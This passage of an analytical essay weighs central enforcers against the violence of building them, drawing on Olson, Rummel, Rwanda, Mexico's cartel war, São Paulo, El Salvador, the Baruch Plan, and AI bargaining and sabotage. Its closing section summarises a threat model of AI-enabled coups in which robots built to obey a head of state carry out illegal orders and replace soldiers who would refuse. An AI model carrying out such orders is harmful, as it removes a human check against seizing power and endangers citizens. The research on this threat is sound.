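Even rivals who can make unbreakable promises may disagree about which deal to make. In the original example, both sides prefer any share for A between 40 and 60 to war. If A binds itself to accept no less than 59, B does best to take 41. But B could also commit first and demand 59 for itself. If both bind themselves to demand 59 at the same time, they fight, and the war is caused by their ability to make unbreakable commitments. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before its rival does, a problem known as a commitment race.

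Systems can also clash without trying to gain an advantage. One might have learned to accept only equal splits, and another to divide a stake according to need or strength. Rejecting unfair offers can be sensible because it discourages exploitation, but two systems with different ideas of fairness may reject each other's offers. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that independent development makes this more likely, because each system learns to bargain with the partners it meets in training. People show similar differences. In one experiment, a player proposed how to divide a sum, and both players got nothing if the other rejected the offer. Average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent of the sum across 15 small-scale societies.

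Two systems can also start with different assumptions about how likely a rival is to be bluffing. If one side thinks its threat is believable and the other thinks the threat is a bluff, the dispute can escalate even though both are reasoning well. Torges doubts that greater intelligence would reliably solve these problems. To agree on a fair rule, the systems would have to choose among reasonable rules that favour different sides, which is another bargaining problem of the same kind. He accepts that many advanced systems might reason their way to a compromise, but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems that do.

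An arbitrator with force could end such a dispute by choosing one split and imposing it. An enforcer that only punished attacks would help less directly, by widening the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If each side faced an expected penalty of 30 for fighting, it would expect 10 from war instead of 40, and A's share could be anything from 10 to 90. Two systems with different standards of fairness would then be more likely to find a split that both could accept. But if both had already bound themselves to demand 59, they would still fight.

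AI developers could reduce the problem earlier by training their systems to use compatible bargaining rules, or by building one joint system. Torges thinks agreeing on this may be easier for developers than for their AI systems, because developers don't yet know which rule would favour them and can more easily see that they would all lose from a war. That advantage shrinks in a close race, where each developer may have fixed how its system bargains before seeing what the others have chosen.

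## Violence in the struggle to become the enforcer

An enforcer could hold armed rivals to their agreements, but it first has to become stronger than all of them. Comparisons of killing before and after states took control mostly leave out the fighting needed to gain that control.

### Why a bid for monopoly can start a war

In the earlier bargaining example, B attacked a rival that was growing stronger. A future enforcer is an extreme case of such a rival, because once it has disarmed B it can set any terms it likes. With the same numbers, an even split gives B 50 and a war gives it 40. Suppose B thinks there is a chance *q* that peace will end with A in complete control and B with nothing. Peace is then worth 50 × (1 − *q*) to B, so B prefers war once *q* is above 20 per cent.

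Weakening the strongest party can also set off a fight among the rest. Suppose a smuggling town is worth 100 to the gang that controls it, and trying to capture it costs 30. A rival with a 20 per cent chance of success would lose 10 on average (20 − 30), so it stays away. If the police arrest the gang's leaders and the rival's chance rises to 50 per cent, it would gain 20 on average (50 − 30) by attacking. Other neighbouring gangs can make the same calculation, so each has a reason to attack first.

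### How European rulers won their monopolies

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compared early modern rulers to racketeers, who sell protection against dangers they partly create. Kings fought foreign rivals, taxed their subjects to pay for the armies, and subdued any lord or town strong enough to resist. *The State as Organized Crime* (Labaree, 2021) summarises Tilly's argument that these rulers were trying to win wars and didn't set out to build a state with a monopoly on violence.

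In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu destroyed the castles of rebellious lords in the 1620s and restricted private armies. They also besieged La Rochelle, a fortified Protestant port, for 14 months. Its population fell from about 27,000 to 5,000, mostly through hunger and disease.

Most rulers who sought a monopoly on violence failed. *The Formation of National States in Western Europe*, a 1975 book edited by Tilly, counts about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Some disappeared through marriage or inheritance, but many disappeared through war.

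The Thirty Years' War was fought partly about the emperor's authority over the German princes. By common estimates, the Holy Roman Empire lost at least 15 per cent of its population between 1618 and 1648, an average of about 500 people per 100,000 per year. That is roughly 45 times the homicide rate of 11 per 100,000 that Eisner gives for Germany and Switzerland in the first half of the seventeenth century. The comparison is rough because the population loss includes people who fled and children who were never born.

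We can't blame all of this on the pursuit of a monopoly. Medieval lords also fought wars, and religion and dynastic claims would have caused some of the later ones anyway. But if we credit kings with the fall in private killing, we should also count the people who died as kings defeated their rivals.

### Two colonial conquests

Colonial governments often justified conquest by pointing to the local feuds it would end. On the island of Malaita in the Solomon Islands, the Kwaio still carried on blood feuds in the 1920s, and the British administration was trying to tax and disarm them. In October 1927 Kwaio warriors killed a district officer, William Bell, and 14 of his party as they collected the tax. According to Roger Keesing and Peter Corris's *Lightning Meets the West Wind* (1980), a punitive expedition then killed about 60 Kwaio. The government also jailed nearly 200, of whom about 30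 died in custody, and hanged six. Many of the police came from northern Malaita and had grudges of their own. Feuding among the Kwaio largely ended afterwards.

The American conquest of the Philippines was far deadlier. From 1899 to 1902, the United States fought a Philippine republic that wanted to govern the islands itself. Historians at the US State Department estimate that the war killed more than 4,200 Americans, more than 20,000 Filipino fighters and as many as 200,000 civilians, who died of violence, famine and disease. The country had roughly 7 million people, so the war may have killed 3 per cent of its population. American officers later suppressed headhunting and feuds among mountain peoples of northern Luzon, such as the Ifugao, but most of the war's dead had nothing to do with those feuds.

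The case for conquest depends heavily on disputed estimates of how violent stateless life was, because they determine how long peace must last to make up for such a toll. Suppose a conquest kills 3 per cent of a stateless people, or 3,000 per 100,000. If killings were running at 500 per 100,000 per year, close to Pinker's figure for the time before states, and the conquest lowers them to 50, it prevents as many deaths as it caused in about seven years. With Ferguson's preferred figure, killings fall from about 67 to 7, and the same conquest takes 50 years to prevent that many deaths. Even if the peace saved more lives than the conquest took, that wouldn't settle the moral question, because the people who died in the conquest were not the ones who later enjoyed the peace.

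Conquest was not always this violent. In the Enga highlands, a few Australian officers with small police detachments stopped most clan warfare. No single clan there could hope to rule the region in the Australians' place, whereas the Philippine republic had an army and a government to lose.

### Mexico's attack on the cartels

In December 2006 Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party (PAN), sent 6,500 federal troops against the drug-trafficking organisations. By the end of his term about 45,000 troops were involved, and more than 50,000 people had died in drug-related violence. Defenders of the campaign argued that the government intervened where gang wars were already getting worse. If so, a simple comparison of places with and without intervention would overstate the number of deaths the campaign caused.

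Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, avoided this problem by studying close elections. Mexican mayors appoint the local police chief, and PAN mayors were more likely to help the PAN government's campaign. Dell compared 70 municipalities where the PAN won by 5 percentage points or less in 2007 or 2008 with 82 where it lost by 5 points or less. The two groups had similar levels of violence before the elections and didn't differ significantly on 25 other characteristics, such as income and distance from the United States.

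A narrow PAN victory added about 33 drug-related homicides per 100,000 people per year during the mayor's three-year term. In a larger sample that included elections up to 2010, it added 27 per 100,000 in the first year. Drug-related killing rose to 5.5 times its earlier level where the PAN narrowly won, compared with roughly double where it narrowly lost.

Most of the dead were traffickers killed by other traffickers, and the location of the killings fits the smuggling-town example. The increase was about 31 per 100,000 where a major organisation controlled the municipality and a rival held territory next door. Where an ally held the neighbouring territory, the increase was about 9 and could have been due to chance, and where only a local gang operated, there was no clear increase. Dell also checked elections between the other two main parties and found that a change in the mayor's party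 made little difference by itself.

She had no data on where the government sent troops, so the evidence linking mayors to crackdowns is indirect. But arrests of senior traffickers were about twice as common after narrow PAN victories as after narrow defeats.

The campaign made it riskier to lead a trafficking organisation without making it much riskier to commit murder. Fewer than 20 per cent of Mexican homicides led to an arrest, and in Chihuahua, a very violent state, the figure for 2010 was 3.6 per cent. A gang could attack a weakened neighbour with little fear that the government would punish it for the killings.

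*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, by Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), measures government action more directly, by studying the capture or killing of 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants between December 2006 and 2010. The comparison group combines other municipalities, weighted so that their earlier homicide trends match those of the places where the captures happened.

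In the six months after a leader's removal, homicides of men aged 15 to 39, which closely track gang killings, rose by 31 to 37 per cent. Homicides among everyone else rose by about 34 per cent. One possible reason is that leaders had restrained local cells, which turned to kidnapping and extortion once nobody was in charge. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened. The results for leaders rest on only 13 municipalities, and a fight that was already developing could have made a leader easier to catch. According to FORRT, which tracks replications, other researchers who reran the original data and code reproduced 13 of the 15 claims they checked.

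Other studies differ on timing. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* (Phillips 2015) found that removing leaders could briefly reduce violence only when the government arrested mid-level ones, and that violence increased later as organisations split. The number of major trafficking organisations grew from 6 in 2007 to 16 in 2011. *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo) reports that the first major military operations did not themselves raise homicides, which suggests that the loss of leaders did more harm than the arrival of troops.

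Mexico's government broke up local monopolies that it couldn't replace with its own. El Salvador later jailed huge numbers of suspected gang members instead of concentrating on leaders.

### One gang's peace in São Paulo

São Paulo seems to show the opposite process. The city's homicide rate fell from almost 50 per 100,000 in 1999 to about 10 in 2013. During part of that period, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), which began as a prison gang, came to dominate the favelas, the city's poor neighbourhoods.

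Biderman, De Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, tested the connection in 510 favelas that the PCC entered at different times between 2005 and 2009. They dated the gang's arrival in each favela by the first call to an anonymous crime hotline that mentioned the PCC. Reported violent crime fell by about 11 per cent after the gang arrived, while property crime didn't change. The estimated effect on homicide alone was also a fall, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

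The hotline reports are imperfect evidence. In May 2006 the PCC launched coordinated attacks on the police, and within two months the share of these favelas with a reported PCC presence rose from 46 to 74 per cent. Some callers had probably just learned the gang's name from the news. Residents living under a gang might also stop reporting crimes, although surveys found no general fall in reporting from favelas.

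Scholars disagree about how much of the city's decline in homicides to credit to the PCC. In *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil*, Freire compares the state of São Paulo with a weighted mix of other Brazilian states. He estimates that government policies such as gun control, imprisonment and better police data saved about 20,000 lives between 1999 and 2009. He notes that the decline began before the PCC consolidated power and also reached small towns and the countryside. But his estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed only in São Paulo, which could include the rise of the PCC.

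Justus, Cerqueira and colleagues (2018) also found no support for the PCC explanation at the state level. Pantaleão (2025), in *Peace Dividends*, objects that they measured the PCC's strength by the number of its attacks in 2006, which reflected the gang's strategy more than its local power. He adds that the PCC spread through most favelas between 2003 and 2006, earlier than Freire assumed, and that killings fell fastest there.

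Even if we accept Biderman and colleagues' result, the effect they measured is small compared with the city's decline in violence. The 510 favelas accounted for about 12 per cent of the city's violent crime, so an 11 per cent fall there would lower the city's total by little more than 1 per cent. The PCC may have reduced violence more in places it entered earlier or outside the favelas, but their study can't show that.

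Their explanation of how the gang kept the peace is still useful. The PCC controlled the prisons and the wholesale drug supply but mostly let local dealers keep their businesses, and it banned killing without its permission. Dealers had less to lose by accepting its authority than if it had taken over their trade, and a dealer who defied it could expect to face its members in prison. In Rio de Janeiro, three gangs each ran the whole trade in their own territory, so capturing territory was worth more and they fought over it often.

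This peace also involved violence, with more than 150 people killed in the attacks of May 2006 and the police retaliation. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, by Lessing and Denyer Willis, describes the PCC as sharply reducing homicide in the slums while also organising attacks that paralysed cities. Nobody is sure how the PCC came to dominate the prisons, so the comparison leaves out any deaths in that earlier struggle.

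### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of atomic production, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto in the Security Council. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

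Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then work out how to enforce the ban. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

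The disagreement over the order of events was a commitment problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its atomic programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The proposed authority didn't solve this problem, because most UN members at the time sided with the United States and Soviet leaders expected the authority to do the same.

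Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and many American officials were reluctant to give up their advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. American leaders didn't try this, and with only about ten bombs in 1946, they might not have won a war quickly. The attempt to create a monopoly by agreement failed without starting a war.

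### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the AI Leviathan, has also argued that states would not let a rival gain a monopoly through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten every other state, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The three expect rivals to respond with sabotage. Spies might corrupt a training run. If that failed, a rival could launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.

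Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, and that states will be discouraged from bidding for dominance because they expect sabotage. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, as in the pooled-computing plan, and allow inspections.

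Sabotage could be tempting in the bargaining example. Suppose it always works, brings no retaliation and lowers B's payoff by only 2. B would then have 48, compared with 40 from a war, and would prefer sabotage to waiting once it put the chance of A's dominance above 4 per cent. A rival that could interfere at little loss to itself would therefore act on much weaker evidence than one whose only option was war.

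But those assumptions are generous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may be unable to tell how close a rival is, so they could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, makes a broader case against relying on the scheme. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas this scheme threatens to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers will soon be able to do.

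Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information, since a state may hold back even if it only fears discovery. They also think the alternatives are worse, which is reasonable if the alternative is an unrestrained race.

Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage often delays a rival without ending the contest. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and the 12-day war that followed killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

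### Agreement, gradual growth and sudden seizure

Agreement appears to be the least bloody way to create a common authority, at least at first. Thirteen American states accepted a federal government between 1787 and 1790 without fighting one another. But they left it unclear whether a state could secede, and roughly 700,000 people died in the civil war of 1861 to 1865 that settled the question. Agreements also tend to succeed among parties that already trust each other or face a common enemy, so the low level of violence may be due as much to the parties as to the method. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union neither trusted each other nor faced a common enemy.

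Gradual growth has a mixed record. It gives a rising power time to win acceptance, but it also gives rivals years to see what is coming and resist. European rulers who threatened to take everything from their rivals fought repeated wars. The PCC let dealers keep most of what they had, and its expansion into the favelas was apparently followed by less violence. How the would-be enforcer treats the losers may therefore matter more than how fast it grows.

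Sudden seizures vary most in how much violence they cause. The Australian officers faced divided clans and met little resistance, while the Americans in the Philippines faced a rival government and fought a devastating war. Mexico's government removed leaders suddenly without taking firm control of their territory, and in many places killing rose. A sudden seizure seems to cause little violence only when the winner is overwhelmingly stronger and can govern immediately afterwards. A government trying to seize a worldwide monopoly through AI would have to disarm states with nuclear weapons. None of the conquests described here involved opponents who could do that much damage before they lost.

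## What enforcers do with their power and what restrains them

A ruler who has disarmed every rival can prevent killing among his subjects, but nobody can easily stop him if he attacks them himself. The case for a central enforcer depends on how often rulers have abused this power and what restrained those who didn't.

### The stationary bandit

Even a selfish ruler has a reason to protect people. The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) illustrates this with China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily, but most people there apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a roving bandit whose army he defeated. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next gang will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, so he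 does better by taking only a share and letting people keep producing. He also gains from preventing murder, because each death loses him a taxpayer. Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle.

The ruler protects people only as far as he profits from it. Suppose he takes a third of all income in tax, and a new patrol would cost 10 and raise the country's income by 24. The country would gain a net 14, but he would collect only 8 in extra tax, so he doesn't hire the patrol. He would pay for it only if it raised income by more than 30. He also raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. Olson thinks the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain taxed this way, and that rulers' appetite for armies, prestige and territory cost their subjects far more than palaces did.

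A ruler who expects to fall soon is more dangerous to his subjects than a secure one. Say a farm is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last 30 years will collect 150 by leaving it alone (ignoring interest), but one who expects to last a year will collect only 5, so he gains more by seizing the farm. He can promise not to, but no court can hold him to it. This is the commitment problem again, and it gets worse as the ruler becomes less secure. Olson thinks the danger of an insecure ruler explains why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why they accepted hereditary succession even though the king's son was rarely the best candidate.

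Olson's theory explains theft better than mass murder. A ruler who cared only about revenue would have little reason to kill peaceful taxpayers, but rulers have killed millions of them out of hatred, fear of revolt, or indifference to the deaths their plans would cause.

### Killing by governments

Cooney (1997), in *From Warre to Tyranny*, reviewed research on lethal conflict, including war, rebellion, homicide and execution. He found a U-shaped pattern in which rates of killing tend to be high where there is no state, lower under states with moderate central power, and high again where the state is extremely strong or centralised.

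The sociologist combined material from anthropology, criminology and political science. Researchers in these fields count deaths in different ways, so we can't use his evidence to compare the two ends of the U precisely. Some of the causation may also run the other way, because governments often centralise power in response to war or revolt. But the pattern still contradicts the simple Hobbesian view that more central power always means less killing.

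In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people from 1900 to 1987 through "democide", roughly four times his figure for deaths in battle. He defined democide as a government's deliberate killing of unarmed people, and included deaths in labour camps and in famines he judged intentional. In *Power Kills* (1997), he argued that the more power governments have, the more of their own citizens they kill and the more wars they start, and that democracies do the least of both.

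The world's population averaged about 2.7 billion over those 88 years, so Rummel's total gives a rate of

169,000,000 ÷ 88 ÷ 2,700,000,000 × 100,000 ≈ 71 per 100,000 per year.

The estimated rate at which twentieth-century governments killed people is about twelve times the world homicide rate in 2021. It is also slightly higher than the 67 killings per 100,000 that Ferguson's preferred figure implies for the earliest foragers. If both figures are right, governments alone killed about as large a share of humanity each year as all killers together did in the distant past. The rate is still well below Pinker's figure of around 500 for stateless societies.

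Rummel's total is probably much too high. He collected other people's published estimates instead of working from archives, and chose a figure between the highest and the lowest, so a few wild guesses could raise the result. The historian Tomislav Dulić examined Rummel's numbers for Tito's Yugoslavia and found them badly inflated. Rummel's largest entry is about 62 million deaths for the Soviet Union. Soviet archives record about 800,000 executions under Stalin and somewhat more than 1.5 million deaths in the labour camps. Estimates based on the archives usually come to less than 20 million, even when they include deaths among deported people and several million famine victims.

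Rummel later raised his world total to 262 million, mainly because he decided that Mao's famine was deliberate and that colonial governments had killed about 50 million people. Much of the total therefore depends on judgements about intent. Even if we cut his original figure by two-thirds, governments would still have killed about 24 people per 100,000 per year, around four times today's homicide rate.

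His claim that power causes the killing is harder to support. The political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them, and such killing was very rare in countries at peace. A government strong enough to prevent civil war may therefore prevent the conditions in which governments are most likely to commit mass murder.

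Rwanda had both a civil war and a state that could reach every village. In about 100 days in 1994, its government organised the murder of at least 500,000 people, most from the Tutsi minority, and hundreds of thousands of ordinary Hutu took part. *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (Heldring, 2021) examines whether the length of time a village had been under central rule affected how many people took part. Some villages had been under central rule much longer than others because Rwanda's precolonial kingdom expanded slowly between 1700 and 1897.

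An extra century of central rule doubled the violence in a village during the genocide, when the government wanted people killed. In the 2019 draft of the study, Heldring put the increase at 8 percentage points, on a measure that averaged 8 per cent. But in the years just before and after, when governments were fighting rebels and wanted calm, an extra century of central rule was associated with 37 per cent fewer violent events.

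He attributes both effects to a habit of obedience. In an experiment, 420 people from either side of an abandoned eighteenth-century border played an anonymous game in which following a simple rule left them worse off. People from the side with a longer history of state rule followed it more often, although nobody was monitoring them. Where they were born mattered more than where they now lived, which suggests that they learned obedience growing up and weren't just responding to local officials. Both effects on violence were also stronger in districts where more people owned radios, which the government used to give instructions.

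The kings might have conquered the most obedient villages first, which would produce the same reversal. To address this, Heldring compared villages by their distance from Nyanza, an early capital from which the kingdom had spread. The area doesn't seem to have had unusually good soil or a dense population before the state began, and the results held up. Adjusting for income and the share of Tutsi in 1990 also made little difference. Distance from Nyanza could still matter in ways he didn't measure, but simple differences in wealth or ethnic make-up are unlikely to explain the results.

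This complicates the theory that trust in government keeps homicide low. Subjects who accept their ruler's authority are easier to keep at peace, but they may also be easier for him to recruit for a massacre.

### Lives saved and lives risked

We can set the benefit of an enforcer against the danger with a simple ledger. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real country. Suppose a country has 10 million people and an enforcer cuts its homicide rate from 30 to 2 per 100,000. That saves

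(30 − 2) × 100 = 2,800 lives a year.

A mass killing of 500,000 people, about the lowest common estimate for the Rwandan genocide, would kill as many people as the enforcer saves in 179 years at 2,800 a year. The enforcer therefore saves lives on average only if it raises the yearly risk of such a killing by less than 0.56 percentage points (2,800 ÷ 500,000). This threshold depends heavily on the assumed death toll.

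| People killed | Years of savings cancelled | Added yearly risk at which the enforcer breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 18 | 5.6% |
| 500,000 | 179 | 0.56% |
| 10,000,000 (everyone) | 3,571 | 0.028% |

Harff's 35 cases of mass killing, spread over 43 years and perhaps 130 countries, come to a rough rate of 0.6 per cent per country per year. That is close to the threshold in the middle row, but most of those killings had far fewer than 500,000 victims, and a peaceful democracy faces a much lower risk than a dictatorship at war.

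The ledger counts only the risk of mass killing that the enforcer adds, because people also commit massacres where there is no state, as at Crow Creek. An enforcer that prevents a civil war might save hundreds of thousands of lives that are not counted in the homicide rate. The benefit also depends on how violent the country already was. If the enforcer cuts homicide only from 3 to 2 per 100,000, it saves 100 lives a year, and the break-even risk for a killing of 500,000 drops to 0.02 per cent a year. The same enforcer might therefore be a reasonable risk in a country with widespread gang violence but a terrible one in Japan, where homicide is already rare.

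A country's experience is a poor guide to whether it is above or below the threshold. With a constant 0.56 per cent annual risk of a mass killing, it would have a 57 per cent chance of going a century without one. Citizens can see a fall in homicide within a year or two, but they may never find out how large a risk they accepted in exchange. The bottom row of the table applies to a worldwide enforcer, since Bostrom's bad singleton would have no neighbours to limit the damage.

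### El Salvador since 2022

El Salvador has made a trade of this kind. Gangs killed 87 people over three days in March 2022, and the legislature approved a 30-day state of exception that lets police make arrests without a warrant. According to Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026), the legislature extended it for the 55th time in September 2026.

Homicide is now extremely rare in El Salvador, according to official figures. ABC News' *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term* (2026) reports 6,656 murders in 2015, or 106 per 100,000 people, and 82 in 2025. The country has about 6 million inhabitants, so the 2025 rate is about 1.4 per 100,000, well below that of the United States. *Gobierno salvadoreño contabiliza 61 homicidios en 2026* (Parada, 2026) gives an official count of 61 for the year up to 17 November. The security minister said that everyone responsible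 for those killings was facing justice.

Police in El Salvador have arrested more than 93,000 people, or about one Salvadoran in 65. CR Hoy's *Denuncian más de 450 muertes en cárceles de El Salvador* (2026) reports that prosecutors admit almost 90 per cent of them are in prison without trial. President Nayib Bukele recently announced a plan that could release about 5,000 people accused of occasionally helping gangs. He insists they are guilty of minor crimes, but an official of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights warned that innocent people might plead guilty to get out.

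The human rights group Cristosal has documented at least 454 deaths in custody. It found that 78 per cent of the dead had no gang ties and 87 cases showed signs of violence. Another group, Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, counts 582 deaths. *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (Mateos, 2026) reported that Amnesty International put the number at 470 in July and accused the government of crimes against humanity.

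Over four and a half years, the two groups' counts average 100 to 130 deaths a year, more than the official number of homicides in 2025. Some of these prisoners would have died of illness anyway, so we can't treat every death as a killing. But critics say the official homicide figures leave out killings in prison, people shot by the police and bodies found in hidden graves. If they are right, the figures the government uses to show its success might omit prisoners whom guards beat to death.

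The crackdown can explain only part of the fall in homicide. There were about 1,150 homicides in 2021, the year before it began, and by that count about 84 per cent of the drop in yearly killings between 2015 and 2025 came before the state of exception. The Salvadoran news outlet El Faro and the US Treasury have both alleged that Bukele's government secretly negotiated with the gangs to reduce killings, which he denies. If the allegations are true, the gangs were partly responsible for the earlier fall, and the killings of March 2022 may have followed the collapse of a deal.

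However, homicide fell by more than 90 per cent between 2021 and 2025, from a level already low for the country. The crackdown probably caused most of this later fall, because the government had detained tens of thousands of suspected gang members, and changes in schooling or trust could hardly have worked so fast. But no comparable part of the country kept its old policing, so researchers cannot measure the crackdown's effect as they did for Brazil's police strikes.

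Bukele's control over the other branches of government grew before the crackdown. In 2021 his party used its legislative supermajority to replace the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional court. In September the new judges ruled that a president could be re-elected once, and Bukele won again in February 2024 with nearly 85 per cent of the valid votes. In July 2025 the legislature allowed unlimited re-election, lengthened the presidential term from five to six years and brought the next election forward to 2027. Bukele defends unlimited re-election by saying that most developed countries allow it for their head of government. That is true of many prime ministers, but parliaments can usually dismiss them at any time.

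Bukele registered on 19 November as a candidate in the election due on 28 February 2027 (Diario Co Latino, *Bukele busca quedarse en el poder hasta 2033*, 2026). *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) reports that the two opposition parties that had candidates in August could together expect less than 3 per cent of the vote. It also cites a June poll in which 80.5 per cent of people approved of Bukele, though most said that criticising the government could have consequences. Fear may have raised his approval rating, but many Salvadorans credit him with making their streets safe.

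Olson's theory can be used to argue for or against the new election rules. A president who expects to stay in office for decades has more reason to look after the country than one who expects to leave soon, but no independent court remains to enforce his earlier promises if he changes his mind.

If El Salvador's crackdown caused the entire fall in homicides from 2021 to 2025, it now saves about 1,070 lives a year. The civil war of 1980 to 1992 killed about 75,000 people, and in about 85 per cent of the abuses reported to the UN's truth commission, witnesses blamed the state's forces or their allies. Another disaster on that scale would kill as many people as the crackdown saves in 70 years, so if the crackdown raises the annual risk of one by 1.4 percentage points, the expected deaths equal the lives saved. Salvadorans cannot learn from homicide statistics whether the loss of independent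 courts has raised the risk by more than that.

### Courts, elections, divided forces and exit

Denmark's government can tax and watch its people far more effectively than any ancient tyrant could, but it kills very few of them. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain this by separating the strength of the state from the strength of the society around it. People have little protection from one another when the state is weak, and little protection from the ruler when the state is strong but society is weak. They argue that liberty exists in a narrow range between these conditions, where state and society are both strong and each has to keep growing to match the other. They call a state in this range a shackled Leviathan.

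The theory fits Cooney's U-shaped pattern if the most centralised states are the ones that society can no longer control. But a society's strength is hard to measure separately from its success in restraining the state, and without a separate measure we could explain any tyranny afterwards by saying that society was too weak. It is more useful to look at how particular restraints work and fail.

A judge can declare an order illegal, but someone else has to enforce the ruling. Courts therefore work best against a ruler who still needs the cooperation of people who respect the courts. El Salvador's legislature ended the constitutional court's independence in a single session, before the mass arrests that the court might have reviewed.

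**Elections.** Voters can remove a bad ruler, and Olson argues that even a selfish majority will take less than a selfish dictator. In his example, the ruler takes a third of national income, and raising one more dollar in tax shrinks that income by three dollars. A dictator gains that dollar but loses a dollar of other tax revenue, so he breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of the country's income loses another dollar in earnings, so it would prefer a lower tax.

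But elections protect people in the majority. Wrongful arrests in El Salvador fall mostly on poor young men, while almost everyone benefits from safer streets, so voters may knowingly accept the arrests in return for safety. Elections also work only if voters are willing to remove leaders who do badly. In the experiments with AI agents, groups almost never removed a manager, even one that was doing badly.

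**Divided forces.** Leaders who overthrow a dictator usually have a strong incentive to become the next one. Olson thinks democracy tends to appear when none of them is strong enough to do so. After England's civil wars and the revolution of 1688–89, no faction could defeat all the others. The safest choice for each was to share a parliament with its rivals, with independent judges and a bill of rights for further protection. Olson adds that the groups have to live mixed together, because otherwise each leader may set up a small dictatorship of his own.

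This restraint conflicts most directly with a central enforcer, which by definition can overpower everyone else. The two are easier to reconcile if the enforcer is a single authority whose forces answer to several people. The plan to pool computing power takes this approach by giving the member states remote off-switches. But armed groups that can check one another can also fight one another, as the members of the Holy Roman Empire did.

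**Exit.** People and money can leave a badly ruled country, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to behave better. Olson notes that capital often flows out of dictatorships into stable democracies, even though it is scarcer in the dictatorships and should earn more there. Some rulers respond by closing the border, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after losing more than 2.5 million people. Exit can also help a dictator by removing his opponents. And it requires somewhere else to go, which people under a worldwide enforcer would not have.

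### The need for many people to obey

A ruler also depends on soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out his orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, lawmakers got in and voted to end it within about three hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse.

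Such refusals are far from guaranteed. Hundreds of thousands of Rwandans took part in the 1994 genocide when their government asked them to. The public is also a weaker check than it may seem, because someone who joins a revolt bears the full risk of being shot but gets only a tiny share of the benefit if it succeeds. Olson thinks this is why determined dictators can survive even when nearly all their subjects would be better off without them. In a crisis, a lot may therefore depend on the officers and officials who have to carry out the order.

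Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. A head of state could then replace people who might refuse an order with machines designed to prioritize his wishes. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

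A head of state wouldn't need to announce that he wanted personal control of military robots to use them in a coup. Davidson and his co-authors describe a military that buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders, including orders that make a coup possible.

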